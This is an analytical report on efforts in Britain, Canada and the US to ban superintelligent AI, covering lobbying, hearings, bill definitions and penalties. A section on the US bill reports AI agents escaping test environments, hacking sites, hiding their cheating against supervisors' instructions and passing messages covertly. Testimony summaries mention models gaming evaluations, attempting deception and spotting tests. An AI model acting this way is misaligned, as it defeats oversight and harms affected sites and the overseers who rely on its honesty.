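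Clement-Jones leaned toward the same view. He had joined a call for international limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence until it could be made safe, and offered the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a precedent. He said incorrectly that every country had signed it within two years. The protocol took effect quickly, in 1989, but did not include every member of the United Nations until 2009. An agreement on superintelligence could also begin with a few important countries, but a country that stayed outside it might do far more damage than one that kept producing ozone-depleting chemicals.

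The opponents mostly took the danger seriously and doubted the remedy:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would probably obstruct it. She wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on.
- Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested an ethics commission and asked ministers to consider making companies submit their models for testing.
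- Lord Patel, also independent, expected moratoriums to fail and feared losing medical advances.
- Lord Stevenson, from Labour, did not want the government to suppress superintelligence at all.
- Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if Western countries tied their own hands.

Markham argued against a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. But he raised a real difficulty for an international moratorium when he said that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Whether he is right depends on how cheap training becomes, as it does for Bateman's comparison with cyber weapons.

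The minister, Baroness Lloyd, presented no plan for a moratorium. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, she listed Britain's existing international work, including a ten-country network on testing AI and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights. She then argued that Britain's security depended on being competitive, and that leading in the development and use of AI was the way to keep the country "safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, interpreted her response as a dismissal of Hunt's request. Her argument works for a danger such as cyberattacks, where a country with better AI can defend itself better, but it does not address Hunt's main fear, that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it.

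### The bill to ban superintelligence

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, urged his government to keep its manifesto promise with a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He then worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. As described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would define superintelligence and let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Like the kill switch proposed in Congress, this power would not stop companies from building more powerful systems.

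On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* described the legislation as a first step toward an international agreement. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Sobel told the Commons nobody knew how to control superintelligent AI, which would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also borrowed the Brexit slogan "take back control" to present the ban as a matter of national sovereignty.

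Under the definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike MIRI's definition, it makes no comparison with human intelligence. It would therefore exclude a brilliant scientific system without this ability, but might include a system that was good at little besides hacking.

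ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or to recklessly risk developing it. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would normally order the model destroyed. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the armed forces would not be exempt.

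Since a company might discover too late that it had built a superintelligence, the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Large suppliers must record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, why |
| Skills | An AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against material improvements, such as filtering training data |
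| Accelerants | AI systems doing a substantial part of AI research themselves | Deliberate work on this is a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence |

The last restriction could seriously affect London-based Google DeepMind, because leading companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. MIRI would also restrict research that speeds up AI, but its published draft agreement depends mainly on numerical limits. Sobel's bill has no equivalent of the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP cap or 16-chip threshold. It leaves many details to ministers and tries to limit what AI can do, which MIRI thought impossible to check in time. ControlAI's answer is to require precautions beforehand and punish recklessness. Under the bill, inspectors could carry out "challenge inspections", a term MIRI also uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention used it long before either group, so the shared wording is little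 evidence of MIRI's influence.

A British ban would not reach a superintelligence built entirely abroad, so under Part 5 of the draft the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition. The agreement should include verification, inspections, enforcement, and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to hold or co-host an international meeting on the subject at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. Their first report would have to set out what Britain wanted from an agreement.

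These clauses put the treaty demand in legal form, with less detail than MIRI's draft agreement and no provision for military strikes. Parliament would take on an unusual role by legally requiring ministers to seek a treaty. But a reluctant government could comply by holding the required meetings and reporting that nobody had agreed.

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had recently become prime minister. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and they wanted the government to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin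 Butler, a former head of the civil service.

This letter is stronger evidence of support for MIRI's aim than the campaign statement, because its signatories asked for both a national ban and international action. But it had fewer supporters. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that more than 125 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation. Some of those who did not sign the letter may have missed it, but others probably wanted regulation without a ban.

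A former defence secretary also helped the campaign. On retiring from the Lords, he wrote in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, that he had long considered nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity and now thought superintelligence a threat of similar scale. He argued for prohibiting superintelligence, which few of the American officials who praised MIRI's book had done. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) found growing support among London politicians for treating AI as a security threat, a weaker position that doesn't require a ban.

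The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that it had little chance of becoming law because it was a private member's bill without government backing. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule also usually get little or no debating time. Sobel wrote that his bill would still force the government to reckon with the threat.

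### The government's refusal

The government announced on the day of Sobel's speech that it would not back the ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. This was consistent with what ministers had said for almost a year. In a November 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lloyd wrote that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used the same words in another answer on Parallel Parliament.

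The government said it took the issue seriously but had not introduced legislation. When a peer asked on 26 January 2026 why it had not even published a consultation, the minister declined to speculate about future bills, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. On 3 February, Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, as Parallel Parliament records. In May, an MP asked for enforceable standards agreed between countries. The minister first cited existing rules at the point of use and new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. In July, the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, which a minister described as a way to seize the opportunities of AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

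At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because, he claimed, Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

Neither copyright law nor the shortage of data centres amounts to a ban. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime, and a company that buys licences or uses its own material may train lawfully. The shortage of data centres may not last, because the government is trying to end it. In January Leong had promised AI growth zones with gigawatts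 of capacity by 2030. If nobody could build a superintelligence in Britain, the campaigners would have a stronger case for an agreement covering the countries where it is possible.

Burnham was more interested in international action than in a domestic ban. He promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and then develop a "new global code to capture its benefits whilst being clear-eyed about its risks". The 70 parliamentarians had asked him to use the presidency, but such a code could leave every company free to pursue superintelligence. He did not commit Britain to seeking a prohibition or to checking whether other countries complied with one.

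Campaigners reject the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones had raised their objection with Lloyd in January, arguing that regulators cannot control how people use a system more intelligent than the regulators. On this view, rules have to apply before a company builds the system. Sobel's answer on timing was that the longer governments delay international talks, the greater the danger of losing control of AI.

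Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from west Wales, took the demand back to the Commons in the autumn. He wanted ministers to restrict the development of superintelligence and pursue an international agreement to control it, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), which previewed his speech on 26 October. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quoted his argument that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can".

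## Testimony in Canada and advice to the United Nations, November 2025 to late 2026

In Canada, unlike in Britain, MIRI put its case to Parliament on the record. MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified to a House of Commons committee on 26 November 2025, at the first hearing of its study of AI. ControlAI did most of the lobbying that followed, and in June 2026 more than 30 MPs and senators backed its call for a verified international ban on superintelligence. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers invited Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, to speak about verification.

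### Bourgon at the ethics committee

The committee deals with access to information, privacy and ethics. Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, a party that favours independence for Quebec, had proposed that it study AI, the challenges it poses and how to regulate it. According to the official transcript of the hearing, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he said of the Statement on Superintelligence, "It blew me away." But *Evidence* (2026) shows that the committee had adopted his motion on 17 September, five weeks before the Future of Life Institute released the Statement. MIRI's book is also unlikely to have prompted the motion, since the book had gone on sale only the day before the committee adopted it. Thériault credited the Statement with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, which comes from the 2023 statement on extinction. He had probably read the older text first and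 later confused the two.

In his five minutes, Bourgon told the members that he had grown up in Ontario and studied at the University of Guelph, then summarised MIRI's argument that the race to superintelligence will probably end in human extinction. As evidence, he cited the models of 2025, which cheated on evaluations, sometimes drove users into a kind of psychosis and showed signs of attempted deception. He was especially concerned that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. A model that can spot a test might behave differently outside it, which is a problem for regulators who rely on tests.

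He asked little of Canada, and none of it required a new law. He wanted its politicians to say publicly that, according to leading experts, the race to superintelligence is far too dangerous, and to start a global conversation about averting the threat. He suggested that the House call the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath, much as Greg Casar later proposed in Washington. He said governments could restrict the specialised chips and enormous data centres that the race depends on, but Canada could not do this alone. It could use its "voice and moral authority", which he tied to the Canadian scientists who pioneered the technology. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn that it could cause extinction.

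He also reassured members that Canadians could keep self-driving cars, drug-discovery tools and "the chatbots of today", and that only the race to AIs that exceed humans in every way had to stop. In his opening statement, he did not mention that the draft agreement would forbid companies to train new models on the scale they had already reached by 2025, and would ban much of the research behind such models. A member who heard only that statement could have supported MIRI's demand without knowing about these restrictions.

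Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked whether preventing the worst case required a moratorium on development until robust regulations were in place. Bourgon did not recommend one for Canada because, as MIRI usually argues, others could still build what one country gave up. Bourgon said the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe was "finding some way to agree with international partners" on which frontiers nobody would push.

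Thériault had read MIRI's proposal for an off-switch and asked Bourgon to explain it. Bourgon admitted that "Branding is hard", since the name suggests a device that shuts down all AI, and said the political will to use the powers involved certainly did not exist yet. MIRI's new model agreement was a first attempt to list what an off-switch would need. Thériault came closer to MIRI's demand for a treaty than any other member that day. He remarked that states have codified and regulated nuclear weapons fairly well, and found it striking that they had not done the same for AI.

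Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked where a global conversation should start. Bourgon named the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but was not sure which would be best and deferred to experts in diplomacy. His answer gave little guidance on the question a middle power most needs answered. Neither he nor the members raised an awkward feature of MIRI's own design. Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at the outset, so Canada would have most of its influence before the talks began and might lose much of it if they succeeded.

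The other witness, Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG testifying in a personal capacity, gave members reasons to wait. He argued that newer, faster and heavier laws are not necessarily better. He described the owner of a CrossFit gym in Saint-Louis-du-Ha! Ha!, a small municipality in Quebec, who wants to use AI to give customers feedback on their movements. He said the European Union's AI Act would require compliance assessments, written policies, human oversight and possibly a register of incidents. This is a good argument against burdening small businesses, but it has little bearing on MIRI's proposal, which would not regulate gyms.

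Guilmain said that he could not define superintelligence, and questioned whether legislators should impose a moratorium on a technology they could not define. He predicted that in five years people would call it something else while the law kept the old word, just as Quebec's code of civil procedure had until recently kept its provisions on fax machines. MIRI's draft agreement partly addresses this problem by limiting the computing power that developers may use for training, which inspectors can measure without a definition of superintelligence. Bourgon did not make this point at the hearing. A fixed limit on computing power also goes out of date, however, as training becomes more efficient.

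Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, sorted people's views on AI into those of doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and thought Bourgon was a doomer. He recalled that scientists had said a person travelling in a car at 100 kilometres an hour would die, and that people had expected the internet to end work. Bourgon agreed that many of these warnings had been wrong but answered that the warnings about nuclear weapons had been right, which shows only that some warnings are justified. His stronger argument was that AI differs from earlier inventions because it may do the thinking that produces inventions, and so "automate the process of automation".

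When Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked about product liability, Bourgon said it could be a useful tool but would not remove the incentive to race. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue. He wanted governments to know who can train the most powerful models, and he questioned whether developers should openly release models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Gurbux Saini, another Liberal, asked which governments Canada could follow. Bourgon recommended Britain's AI Security Institute and said Canada could probably hire its own experts for the same work. This was his most practical advice for a government unwilling to seek a treaty. He also told Saini that an AI model had helped him write his speech.

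Eight members questioned the two witnesses, spending much of their time on privacy law, European rules and the burden on business. None of the members endorsed a ban or an international agreement.

### The hearings that followed

Thériault asked whether Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was naive to focus more on AI's economic benefits than on regulating it. Bourgon replied that it depended on the kind of AI. He supported using AI to speed up science, but thought it would be a mistake to let companies do whatever they wanted as they scaled up to very powerful systems. The committee had not yet been able to question Solomon. Its chair, the Conservative John Brassard, said it had contacted him eight or nine times without getting a date. Solomon appeared ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026).

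Before then the committee heard several witnesses who shared MIRI's concern. On 1 December, according to the House of Commons transcript, it heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy asked for more than Bourgon had. He wanted an international agreement that would also restrict and monitor precursors to superintelligence, such as AI that improves itself. He also wanted Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, because such a system could overpower "even Canada's national security apparatus". Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, which ControlAI drafted, later took a similar approach to precursors.

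Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada testified on 26 January. David Krueger testified a week later, and openparliament.ca lists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as witnesses at the same meeting. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Samuel Buteau, who leads its work in Canada, also testified in the series.

Andrea Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to these hearings. The timing allows for this but doesn't prove it. ControlAI's account of its Canadian work covers "just over 9 months" and mentions February 2026, so the work can hardly have started before late May 2025, which would have left less than four months to prompt Thériault's motion. One conversation with the right MP might have been enough, but Thériault said at Bourgon's hearing that his interest came from what he had read. The witness list is better evidence of ControlAI's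 influence. Of the witnesses, Miotti and Buteau worked there, Alfour had helped found it, and Leahy later became its US director. MIRI announced Bourgon's testimony in its newsletter but didn't explain how the invitation came about.

The study soon slowed. In April 2026 Brassard complained that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping the committee from focusing on AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). By early December the committee does not appear to have published a report on the study or made any recommendations to the government based on it.

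ControlAI also testified to the House industry committee and to the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. Leahy spoke to senators by video on 15 April, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. Days later, The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) described a Senate witness who wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development. The witness argued that a ban would protect democracy as well as guard against extinction, which gives senators who doubt the extinction argument another reason to support it.

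The Senate's human rights committee studied AI from February to May 2026, heard from ControlAI, accepted a written submission from the group as evidence, and later published a report. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* summarises findings on jobs, education, workplace surveillance and discrimination by algorithms, and the committee called for an approach based on human rights. Bourgon had told the House committee that harms like these were real and important but were not his subject.

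### The lawmakers' call for an international ban

In early June 2026, ControlAI launched a public campaign in Canada. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counted more than 30 MPs and senators supporting it at launch. The signatories want protection from superintelligence to be a national security priority. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to seek a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries that would ban superintelligence.

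The lawmakers therefore supported an international agreement, whereas ControlAI's first British statement had asked only for binding national regulation. "Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote during arms talks with the Soviet Union. By using it, the signatories committed themselves to verification, the part of MIRI's proposal that sceptics find hardest to believe in. But they did not say who would verify compliance, what the limits would be or what should happen to a country that refused.

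The statement's wording came from ControlAI. It defines a superintelligent AI system as one that can escape human control, endanger national security on its own and destabilise relations between states. ControlAI's supporters in Britain had put the same definition into their amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Bourgon's testimony may have made some Canadian MPs more receptive, but the statement contains none of MIRI's distinctive terms, and none of the experts whose endorsements ControlAI printed beside it are from MIRI.

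ControlAI's list of supporters has 13 entries, but one is from Martin Champoux, who signed for all the Bloc's MPs. The other 12 are four Conservative MPs, three Liberal MPs, an independent MP and four senators. The Bloc therefore accounts for most of the supporters, and Champoux's entry is better evidence of his party's position than of what each of its MPs thinks about superintelligence. Still, a whole parliamentary party had backed an international prohibition, which no party at Westminster had done. The Bloc is not in government, and only three MPs from the governing Liberals had signed. All three, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, had served in cabinet.

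The government released its national AI strategy within days of the launch. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Tessari L'Allié considered the bill a good first step but thought its effectiveness would depend on the details, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Neither the strategy nor the bill is likely to have been a response to the campaign, since governments usually spend months preparing them.

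In late September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would look into the safety of AI (L'Écho de Laval: *Le Parlement va se pencher sur la sécurité de l'IA, dit Carney*). By December MPs from several parties were interested in creating a standing committee on AI. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, describes MPs engulfed by studies of how AI affects different industries and groups. A permanent committee would have more time for the questions that Brassard's committee had struggled to reach, but MPs who support creating one may not support a ban.

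### Scher and the Secretary-General's advisers

Around the time of Bourgon's testimony, MIRI announced that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had invited Scher to speak about AI verification on an expert panel. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the board in 2023 to advise him on science and technology, but it cannot negotiate agreements or bind governments. Its first members included Bengio, who had praised MIRI's book.

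Scher was a natural choice because he had just led the work on a draft agreement that depends on monitoring chips and data centres. But verification is also the part of MIRI's work most useful to people who reject its main demand. Two countries that agreed only to limit military AI, or to warn each other of large training runs, would still need a way to check each other's compliance. An invitation to discuss verification is therefore weak evidence that the board was considering a halt. MIRI mentioned the panel in an appeal for donations and did not say what Scher told the board or how its members responded.

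The panel was one of the few documented cases in which MIRI's governance researchers advised an international body. They had also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025, and tried to make the rules more relevant to the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. According to MIRI, the team still focused most of its effort on the American federal government.

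Any later advice from the board could be traced to Scher only if it contained specific wording, such as MIRI's own numerical thresholds. General support for monitoring chips would be much weaker evidence of Scher's influence, because many other researchers have proposed it. Guterres's call in November 2026 for a global framework with independent oversight is similarly weak evidence, because such a framework would need some form of verification whoever had advised him.

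## The US bill to ban superintelligence, September to December 2026

On 23 September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban building superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the country to seeking an international ban. Earlier bills on loss of control had not addressed other countries. MIRI had no documented role in the bill. A Republican Congress six weeks from an election was never likely to pass it in 2026.

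### The break-ins and a resignation

The bill followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly got out of their test environments. In the best-known case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide the cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. When Sen. Sanders's office announced the bill, it noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

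In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board, and that company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks (cited in Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Six research groups then said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

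Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". The incidents support one of MIRI's premises, that developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. They are weaker evidence that AI would cause human extinction, since these agents were cheating on a task and people eventually found them.

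Then Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously. He suggested in a widely read post that a pause might be a solution. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Sanders cited this post in a letter inviting fellow senators to a briefing. But the 3 September press release in which Sanders and Casar first announced their bill cites the break-ins and doesn't mention Coxon. The break-ins probably prompted the bill, and the resignation helped Sanders get his colleagues' attention afterwards.

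### A conference and a briefing

On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. The Associated Press reported that Sanders had appeared at a conference that week alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, and this was almost certainly the same event. Both men had already opposed data centres, and Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but the AP report does not list him among the supporters of Sanders's bill.

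The next day, two days after the Senate returned from summer recess, Sanders held his private briefing at the Capitol. He had invited senators from both parties and set aside an hour. In his letter, he told them that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions about this issue" and promised leading experts on the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra.

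MIRI was not on the panel, and Stan pointed out that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was either. At Schumer's forum in 2023, where MIRI's Bourgon spoke, senators heard predictions of doomsday scenarios. Cotra could tell them what a company's agents had already done, which would probably persuade a sceptical senator more than any of MIRI's arguments about the future. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, had also spoken at Sanders's April forum, so his organization had the most visible access to Sanders of the groups campaigning for a prohibition.

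Press reports do not name the senators who attended or give their number. The briefing therefore counts only as a meeting, the lowest level on the scale of uptake. Curi's description of it as bipartisan, made a week beforehand, is not evidence that Republicans were interested.

### What counts as superintelligence

The bill's definition has two parts, and the first changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, described a ban on any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they unveiled three weeks later apparently dropped "match". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition across domains. *Sanders superintelligence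 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which cites the bill's text, describes a system that beats people in most domains or tasks.

The second part covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the summary, this part had mentioned only disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system needs to meet only one of the two parts to be illegal.

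Suppose a company builds a system that drafts contracts, reads X-rays and writes software as well as a competent professional in each job, but never better. Under the summary of 3 September, the company would have committed a crime and the government would have had the system destroyed. Under the version of 23 September, the system falls outside the first part of the definition, because it matches human professionals but does not exceed them.

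It might still fall under the second. One copy of such a system could hardly overthrow a government, but a company can run thousands of copies at once, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous largely because more than a thousand of them coordinated. A court would have to decide whether "a system" means one copy or the whole group. Speed raises a similar problem. If the system takes one minute to draft a contract that takes a lawyer a 40-hour week, it works 2,400 times as fast but produces nothing a lawyer could not. The sponsors' summary leaves open whether that exceeds human performance, and whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or the best specialist in the field.

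With the word "match" included, the bill could have outlawed products already on sale, because some models of 2026 arguably match an average adult at a broad range of written tasks. Dropping the word avoids that, but it lets companies build AI equal to human researchers once the pause is over. MIRI would object because such systems could speed up the work on their successors, and the first system to clearly exceed people might be one that nobody could switch off.

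Both halves of the definition have a precedent. The first half, like the bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, includes systems that only match people across most tasks. The second half closely resembles MIRI's draft agreement, which defines an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the wording became closer when the sponsors added "destruction" to their text. This resemblance is the best evidence that somebody who worked on the bill had read MIRI's draft, but it is limited to a phrase, and every group that campaigns on the subject shares the same fear.

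### The pause, the department and the penalties

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The pause would apply to "advanced AI", which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would give the department scientific and technical advice.

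The condition for ending the pause would let politicians lengthen or shorten it. Creating a cabinet department takes time, even when it can be built from existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security opened in early 2003, about two months after Congress created it, but it absorbed 22 existing bodies, and AI has no comparable bodies to absorb. Senators who wanted the pause to last could delay the department further by refusing to confirm a secretary. A president who wanted to end the pause would have reason to hire quickly and write lenient rules. The bill's effect on the most advanced AI would then depend on the department's first rules, and the president, who opposes regulation, would appoint the person in charge of writing them.

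The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples were the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The sponsors' earlier summary was closer to Stan's account, because under it the new agency would have supervised the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

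A prosecutor could argue that a strict ban on deception covers many current systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to conceal their cheating, and Bourgon had told Canadian MPs in 2025 that models of that year showed signs of attempted deception. If the department only had to monitor such signs and have them removed, companies could keep their models but would have to retrain them. Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, which he introduced five days after the American announcement, also regulates precursors. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, while the sponsors of the American bill credit no outside group in their summary.

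Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve. Sobel's bill would allow life imprisonment, but the American penalty for companies is harsher than a British fine of 10% of turnover. The threat may be too large to be credible against Google or Microsoft, because a government would hesitate to close a company that so many other businesses depend on.

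### The bill and the draft agreement

MIRI wrote its draft agreement for states, while Sanders and Casar wrote their bill for US companies, which explains many of the differences between the two.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Permanently, AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity; temporarily, development of other advanced AI | Superintelligence, nearly all training above a fixed cap, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train |
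| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP, a cap at 10²⁴, and a register of clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Verification | A federal department reviews companies' plans and monitors their most advanced systems | Chip registers, foreign inspectors on site, and intelligence services |
| Enforcement | Prison, dissolution of companies, supervised destruction of a superintelligence | Challenge inspections and sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
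| Duties between states | None; American officials must pursue agreements | Each state bans superintelligence at home and helps, or does not obstruct, efforts to stop it elsewhere |

The bill's threshold is ten times MIRI's cap. At the price MIRI assumes for training, a run at the cap would cost about $1 million and a run at the bill's threshold about $10 million. Training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 would break MIRI's cap, but an American company could do it without permission during the bill's pause. Hawley and Blumenthal had set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher than Sanders and Casar's.

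A fixed threshold also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Models below the threshold would therefore become more capable the longer the pause lasted. MIRI would restrict the research behind these savings, but the sponsors' summary contains no such rule. The permanent ban would not weaken in this way, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation its training took. But officials could apply it only after somebody had built the system, which is why MIRI chose limits on computation.

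The bill would make it American policy "to pursue international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department toward agreements to ban it. This is wording in a bill, the highest degree of uptake defined earlier, and it goes beyond a "sense of Congress" because it gives named departments a task. But the summary does not specify what an agreement should contain, how countries would check on one another, or when the diplomats should report, all of which Sobel's bill covers more specifically.

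The bill instructs the government to negotiate with China and also to restrict China's access to chips through export controls. These aims are in tension, and the bill leaves the president to decide which matters more. He could also treat the instruction to negotiate as advice, since the Constitution leaves the conduct of negotiations to him.

The bill differs most from MIRI's proposed agreement in its timing. The agreement would bind the United States and China at the same time, while the bill would stop American companies on the day it became law, whatever China did. MIRI estimates that the United States stopping alone would gain about six months.

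### Whether MIRI had a part in it

Little connects MIRI with the bill apart from the similar wording in the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Sanders early in the year, but other researchers briefed him too, and he had since held two events on the danger without a MIRI speaker. The sponsors' announcement doesn't name MIRI, and neither do the AP and Roll Call reports on the bill's unveiling.

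MIRI published several pieces that autumn, including a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and another on agents that could operate outside human control. One post opened with Coxon's resignation and the calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. None of the summaries on MIRI's updates page mentions Sanders, Casar or their bill. MIRI tends to publicise support it receives. In June, its *Announcing* (2026) highlighted the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had closed a debate with Soares and others by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI would probably have publicised a prominent endorsement of the bill too, though a line inside a longer post is easy to miss. Its own position on the bill, if it took one, is undocumented.

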